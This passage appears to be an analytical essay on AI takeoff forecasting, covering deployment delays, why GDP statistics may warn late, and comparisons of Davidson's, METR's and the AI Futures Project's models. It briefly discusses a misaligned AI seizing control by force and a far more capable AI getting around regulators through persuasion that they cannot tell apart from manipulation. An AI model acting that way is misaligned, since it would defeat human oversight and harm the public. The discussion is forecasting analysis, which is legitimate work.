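Anthropic's current policy could also create a gap between internal and public AI, but for a different reason. Amodei has paused the general release of new frontier models until the company's misuse filters improve, while Anthropic's researchers have to wait only 14 days.

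There are several reasons to doubt that holding AI back would lead to a sudden impact.

- **Laboratories need money.** Davidson expects even laboratories that give priority to research to sell the most profitable applications, both for the income and to attract investors. If they didn't, others could specialise in serving customers. Google's behaviour in 2026 fits this, since Kavukcuoglu links AI's help with research to faster releases of Gemini models.
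- **Release is only the start of deployment.** A law firm with a necessary delay of a year still needs that year if the tool is superhuman, unless the AI makes some of the steps unnecessary.
- **Customers need computing power too.** In an illustrative example from Larsen and Dean, a laboratory cuts capability research from 64% of its computing power to 19%, and the customers' share rises from 19% to 51%. That is less than a threefold increase. More efficient software could stretch it much further, but the chips would still limit how quickly millions of firms could hand over their work.

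In Davidson's other scenario, regulations keep early AI out of most workplaces until a far more capable system finds ways around them, for instance by persuading regulators with honest arguments or doing much of the installation itself.

Persuasion is unlikely to work equally well on every barrier, however. It doesn't shorten clinical trials or building projects, and Davidson himself expects many people to remain cautious because AI decisions will feel "creepy and weird". Regulators would also have a good reason to resist, because they can't distinguish honest advice from manipulation if they can't check the arguments of a system much cleverer than they are.

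In Davidson's extreme case, a misaligned AI takes control by force and doesn't need anyone's permission. Developers are trying to prevent this, and they train AI for useful work rather than for seizing power. These are reasons to think a takeover is less likely, but they wouldn't make it more gradual if it happened.

### Why economic statistics may warn late

Davidson considered measuring takeoff by GDP growth, which is easy to observe. But according to Open Philanthropy's edition of his summary, AI capabilities might grow explosively while GDP responds little or very late.

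In 2023, he put the chance that AI would add less than $3 trillion a year to world output before it could disempower humanity at about 15%. He excluded AI's work on AI research from the $3 trillion, so even a very rapid acceleration of research inside the laboratories would not count towards it.

Davidson's 15% probability is fairly low because $3 trillion is a low threshold. It corresponds to automating only about 6% of cognitive tasks, and he expected AI to be able to do more than 60%, and probably more than 85%, before it could disempower humanity. People are also trying hard to make money from AI. He also thought human-level AI was unlikely before 2030, by which time AI might already be adding $3 trillion. That reason is much weaker now. According to ronbodkin's post, the AI Futures Project's median date for AI that outperforms top experts is July 2027. Unless AI's contribution to output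 is also arriving that much sooner, Davidson's reasoning should now give a probability above 15%, though he called the original figure especially uncertain.

Suppose AI goes from being able to do 20% of tasks to all of them in 18 months, and firms take three years to use each new ability. Firms will then not use AI for the first 20% of tasks until 18 months after it can do them all. A government that waited for GDP statistics to show the effect of that use before preparing for human-level AI would start 18 months late.

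Figures for individual industries could give an earlier warning than national figures. If software companies in the same example took only six months to adopt AI, they would use it for 20% of their work a year before AI could do everything. National output would hardly change at that point, because software companies are a small part of the economy. A fall in hiring at a few fast adopters would also barely affect national employment.

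Weak growth is also ambiguous because it could mean either that AI can't do much or that it can do a great deal but firms aren't using it. Tests of what AI can do help to distinguish these explanations, as do measurements of how much it speeds up research, but outsiders can see little of the data on research speed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk.

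Larsen and Dean want AI companies to regularly disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor to verify the figures. If the share of a laboratory's computing power used for research rose while the share serving customers fell, this could be an early sign that it was keeping its best AI for itself, long before any effect on output.

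## When an approximation is good enough

The error from leaving a deployment delay out of a forecast depends on how much AI improves during the delay. A model can leave out a five-year delay if AI hardly changes in that time, because firms using five-year-old AI lose little, but its forecast will be far off if AI becomes a hundred times better.

### How large the error is

Suppose AI capability grows at a steady continuous rate g, and firms always use AI that is L years old. Capability grows by a factor of e^(gL) in L years, so the level that firms use is below the current level by the fraction

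1 − e^(−gL)

| Growth of capability per year | One-month delay | One-year delay | Five-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.25% | 3% | 14% |
| 20% | 1.7% | 18% | 63% |
| 100% | 8% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 230% (tenfold a year) | 17% | 90% | 99.999% |

The last row is close to the recent rate of progress, since Forethought estimates that effective training compute grows about tenfold a year. A forecaster who can tolerate a 10% error can ignore a delay of up to three and a half years if capability grows by 3% a year, but only up to 17 days if it grows tenfold a year.

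A 90% shortfall in effective compute need not reduce output by 90%. On the curve in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, between 20% and full automation, each tenfold increase in effective compute lets AI perform roughly another 20 percentage points of cognitive tasks. If effective compute grows tenfold in a year, a one-year delay would therefore leave the share of tasks firms have automated about 20 percentage points below the share AI can perform.

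A constant correction is exact as long as growth is steady. With 3% annual growth, continuously compounded, and a five-year delay, the modeller sets the deployed level 14% below the available level in every year, and the growth rate needs no correction. If growth suddenly rises from 3% to 100%, deployment keeps growing at 3% for another five years, so the correction should be 67% after one year, 88% after two and 99.3% after five. A modeller who still uses 14% after five years overstates deployment almost 130-fold.

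The form of the delay also matters when growth is fast. If firms catch up gradually with an average delay of T years, and AI grows at a steady rate g, firms use AI at 1/(1 + gT) of the current level. With an average delay of five years and 3% growth, that is 87%, almost the same as under a fixed lag. At 100% growth it is 17%, compared with 0.7% under a fixed lag.

### Which questions need an explicit delay

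| Question | What is usually enough |
|---|---|
| When will AI be able to do everything? | A later adjustment |
| How long will capabilities takeoff last? | A later adjustment if it lasts many years, otherwise an explicit delay |
| How long will impact takeoff last? | A narrower gap if the delay shrinks steadily; no correction if it is constant; otherwise an explicit delay |
| What will output be in a given year? | A constant correction while growth is steady, an explicit delay once it accelerates |
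| How much warning will the economy give of dangerous AI? | An explicit delay |

Only delays in AI research, chip production and investment affect the date of full capability. The research delays are probably short, much smaller than the uncertainty about everything else. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI that the leading laboratory would rather keep than its human software engineers. Kokotajlo's 80% range ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. With ranges this wide, it is good enough to run the simulation and then move the date by two months.

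An approximation of deployment delays is not good enough for estimating the cost of a compulsory wait, because the delay is what is being studied. The AI Futures Project now explicitly simulates the training of the leading AI model, partly to predict the effects of policies that limit computing power for AI development.

Narrowing the gap cannot approximate the effect of research delays on the length of capabilities takeoff, because it shortens takeoff while the delays lengthen it. Adding time to the model's result afterwards works if takeoff lasts many years. In a one-year takeoff, a delay of a few months interacts with the acceleration, so the model's equations should include it. For impact takeoff, a narrower gap can approximate a delay only if the delay shrinks steadily.

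Output in a given year is harder to approximate because the timing has to be right. A narrower gap can reproduce the course of deployment but place it, for example, a year too early. If output grows by 3% a year, that error changes the forecast by 3%. In Davidson's simulation, output doubles in 0.7 years when full automation is a year away, and at that pace a one-year error changes the forecast by a factor of 2.7.

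Estimates of the warning time between AI's visible economic impact and the arrival of dangerous AI need to account for deployment delay even when growth is slow. Slow adoption postpones the visible impact but hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives. Without a delay, a model always predicts that the impact will come first, however narrow the gap. A forecaster can subtract the delay from the model's warning time afterwards, but this requires the same estimate of the delay's length as modelling it explicitly.

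Unfortunately, modelling delays explicitly is most useful where AI forecasters have a weak record. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) notes that the technical forecasts in Kokotajlo's scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* held up, but the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not. How soon hospitals and regulators accept AI depends on politics and culture as well as technology.

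### The case for fewer parameters

Explicit delays add parameters, and there is little evidence for setting them. Lags from the steam age may not carry over to AI that helps to install itself, and nobody has yet seen how long firms take to adopt AI that can do most jobs. Better data on delays would not be enough, because the error depends on the product of the growth rate g and the delay L. If the delay is between one and three years and growth is between 50% and 150% a year, the shortfall is anywhere from 39% to 99%. A simulation that puts 50% deployment in March 2029 therefore looks far more precise than its inputs allow.

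Complex models are also hard to check. The AI Futures Project's model, which forecasts when AI will automate programming and then AI research, has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) offers an alternative with 8. It describes the larger model as very complex and too sensitive to one parameter, which sets whether the length of tasks AI can do doubles faster each time. Changing that parameter could move the forecast for full automation of programming from 2028 to 2049.

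The simpler model has two equations:

f = σ(v · [ln(C·S) − ln E])

dS/dt = (N/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

Here f is the share of AI research tasks that AI has automated, C is computing power, S is software efficiency, and E is the effective compute at which AI does half the tasks. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a share between 0 and 1, and v sets how quickly better AI leads to more automation. N is the number of human researchers (METR writes L), who do the remaining 1 − f of the tasks, which multiplies their effective labour by 1/(1 − f). The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labour and computing power, and β sets how quickly software improvements get harder to find.

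The median forecast is that AI will have automated more than 99% of AI research by late 2032. Around the time of that forecast, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The Automated Coder is an easier milestone, so we would expect an earlier date. METR concludes that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification. However, some of the simplifications push the date in opposite directions, so similar results do not show that each one has little effect on the date.

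Simplifying the model made the forecast more confident. Only β and v change the forecast date much. Even a β of 0.9, near the top of its range, gives 2034, and a date after 2036 would require unfavourable values of both parameters. One of the larger model's developers found this implausibly confident, and the METR note's author agreed that their overall view was more uncertain. The simpler model also does not cover takeoff after AI surpasses human researchers, because it does not represent research taste, the skill of choosing what to investigate, as a separate ability.

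### When calibration absorbs the delay

METR's model has no deployment delay, but its equations show when leaving one out is harmless. If researchers use AI that is L years old, f depends on the effective compute of L years ago, which is lower by a factor of e^(gL). Multiplying E by e^(gL) has exactly the same effect. METR sets E by assuming that AI was making researchers between 1.33 and 2 times as productive in January 2026. An estimate like this reflects the AI that researchers were using, so E already includes the delay, and a separate lag would count it twice.

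This approximation works until growth accelerates. By METR's figures, effective compute was growing 13-fold a year (5-fold from software and 2.6-fold from computing power). At that rate, a three-month delay raises E by a factor of 1.9. If g later doubles, the same delay should raise E by a factor of 3.6, but the model keeps the old value. With a middle value for v, the model might give 90% automation when the true figure is 88%, so human labour seems to go 10 times as far when it really goes 8.2 times as far. Since α is only about 0.2, the model overstates the speed of research by about 4%, which is too small an error to justify adding a ninth parameter.

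A three-year delay, which is more plausible for the wider economy, would produce a large error. If the same curve applied there, and growth had been at the doubled rate for three years, the model would give 90% automation when firms actually used AI for 38% of tasks.

### Agreement between simple and complex models

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues reduced their own forecast to three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that the Automated Coder would arrive once they were 20 times as fast. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times the unassisted speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Kokotajlo's overall median was November 2027, and the full model's was December 2027, about five months earlier than the three-number estimate.

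That agreement was weak evidence that the models were right, because models that share inputs can easily make the same errors. Within three months, METR's study of Anthropic suggested, by Lifland and colleagues' reading, that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the full model, the most aggressive, the chance of so large a speed-up by then had been less than 4%.

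More careful modelling can also move a forecast in the wrong direction. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecast full automation of programming three to five years later than the group's previous model, in significant part because it assumed less help from AI before that point. If METR's estimate is right, that help was arriving faster than in the group's older, more aggressive scenario, *AI 2027*.

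The November update also applied simple and complex methods to the new evidence. Extrapolating the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line put the arrival of AI that can replace the best human researchers in July or September 2027. The full model, restricted to runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, gave February 2027. Its date was earlier partly because it started from better research taste and partly because it included AI's growing contribution to its own progress. When the group also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026, the full model again forecast slower progress.

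### Bottlenecks added to tame a model

Modellers may be tempted to add delays because they dislike a result. Epoch AI added GATE's optional frictions after looking for ways to "tame" the model's very high growth predictions. Potlogea and Ho worry that the more bottlenecks they add for this purpose, the more they may be forcing the model to produce the outcome they want. The default version leaves out the frictions for this reason. The worry also applies to deployment delays, since a long enough lag can bring almost any growth forecast down to a plausible-looking figure.

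Leaving a delay out of a model assumes that the delay is zero. A modeller who cannot choose between one year and ten has no reason to choose zero, which is almost certainly too low. However, nobody can suspect the modeller of tuning a delay of zero, so a run without delays is useful as a limiting case, provided that readers know it is one.

Choosing the delay before seeing its effect on the forecast reduces the temptation to pick one that gives a particular answer. The AI Futures Project's forecasters tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, and disclosed that Lifland had seen the simple model's output before setting his. GATE's frictions slowed growth less than Potlogea and Ho had expected, which is some evidence that the frictions were not chosen to get a particular answer.

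### Finding out whether a delay matters

A modeller can begin with a single lag and vary it over a wide range. Suppose AI can do 20% of tasks in year 0 and gains 20 percentage points a year, and the question is whether automation guarantees that output doubles by year 4. By the 1/(1 − x) rule, firms must use AI for half of all tasks by then, which requires a lag of at most 2.5 years. The modeller only has to judge whether the lag is longer than 2.5 years.

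Using a range of lags is also better than using the average lag. If the lag is equally likely to be one year or four, the guaranteed output in year 4 is 5 times the original level with a one-year lag and 1.25 times with a four-year lag, for an average of 3.1 times. A model that uses the average lag of 2.5 years gives only 2 times.

The usual sensitivity test changes one parameter and keeps the rest at their default values. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* recommends averaging over the other parameters' possible values instead, and testing parameters in pairs. This is particularly important for delays. In Davidson's paired runs, removing AI's contribution to its own progress added half a year in the aggressive scenario and 48 years in the slowest one, so a test at the default values would be a poor guide to the effect in either scenario.

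In published tests, adding bottlenecks has mostly changed forecasts moderately. One reader of METR's note generalised its model to include bottlenecks, expecting them to be crucial, and found that they delayed automation by perhaps two years. The shape of the automation curve and the growth of computing power mattered more. When the AI Futures Project began to simulate training time explicitly, takeoff became somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs became less likely. Halstead also allows for unforeseen obstacles by giving each run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum for the step from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts.

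All these tests concern AI research. To test whether a delay in the wider economy matters, a modeller can run the same model with and without the lag, using the same random draws for every other parameter. If both versions lead to the same answer to the question at hand, the version without the lag is good enough.

Davidson's model can also be checked against past data. The reviewer suggested starting it in 2012 to see how well it predicts the following ten years, and identifying its earliest surprising predictions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra and Davidson expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but the actual figure was about 200%. With Epoch AI's updated figures, Davidson's model gives human-level AI in 2030. Underestimating algorithmic progress would also have spoiled a correction for delays, because using year-old algorithms means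 losing a factor of 1.3 by the original estimate and 3 by the later one.

More recent forecasts have also been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts all expected too little progress over 18 months. If forecasters still underestimate growth, they will also underestimate how far deployment lags behind.

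The METR model probably can't be tested on data from before 2026, because AI automated very little AI research before 2025. Data on adoption by firms go back slightly further and allow a rough test of a logistic curve, on which the ratio of users to non-users grows at a constant percentage rate. The share of firms using AI, as measured by the US Census Bureau's original question, rose from 3.7% to about 10% in 26 months, so this ratio almost tripled. If the ratio grew at the same rate on the bureau's broader question, the share would have risen from 17.3% in early November 2025 to about 25% by early October 2026, and the bureau measured 24.6%.

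The match is partly luck, since the 10% is a rounded figure and the questions differ. But a simple adoption curve would have been good enough to predict how many firms used AI, even in a year when AI's abilities grew enormously. A model in which better AI quickly shortened the delay would have predicted too many users. The share of work that firms hand over to AI matters more for output, but the surveys have not measured it for long enough to allow the same test.
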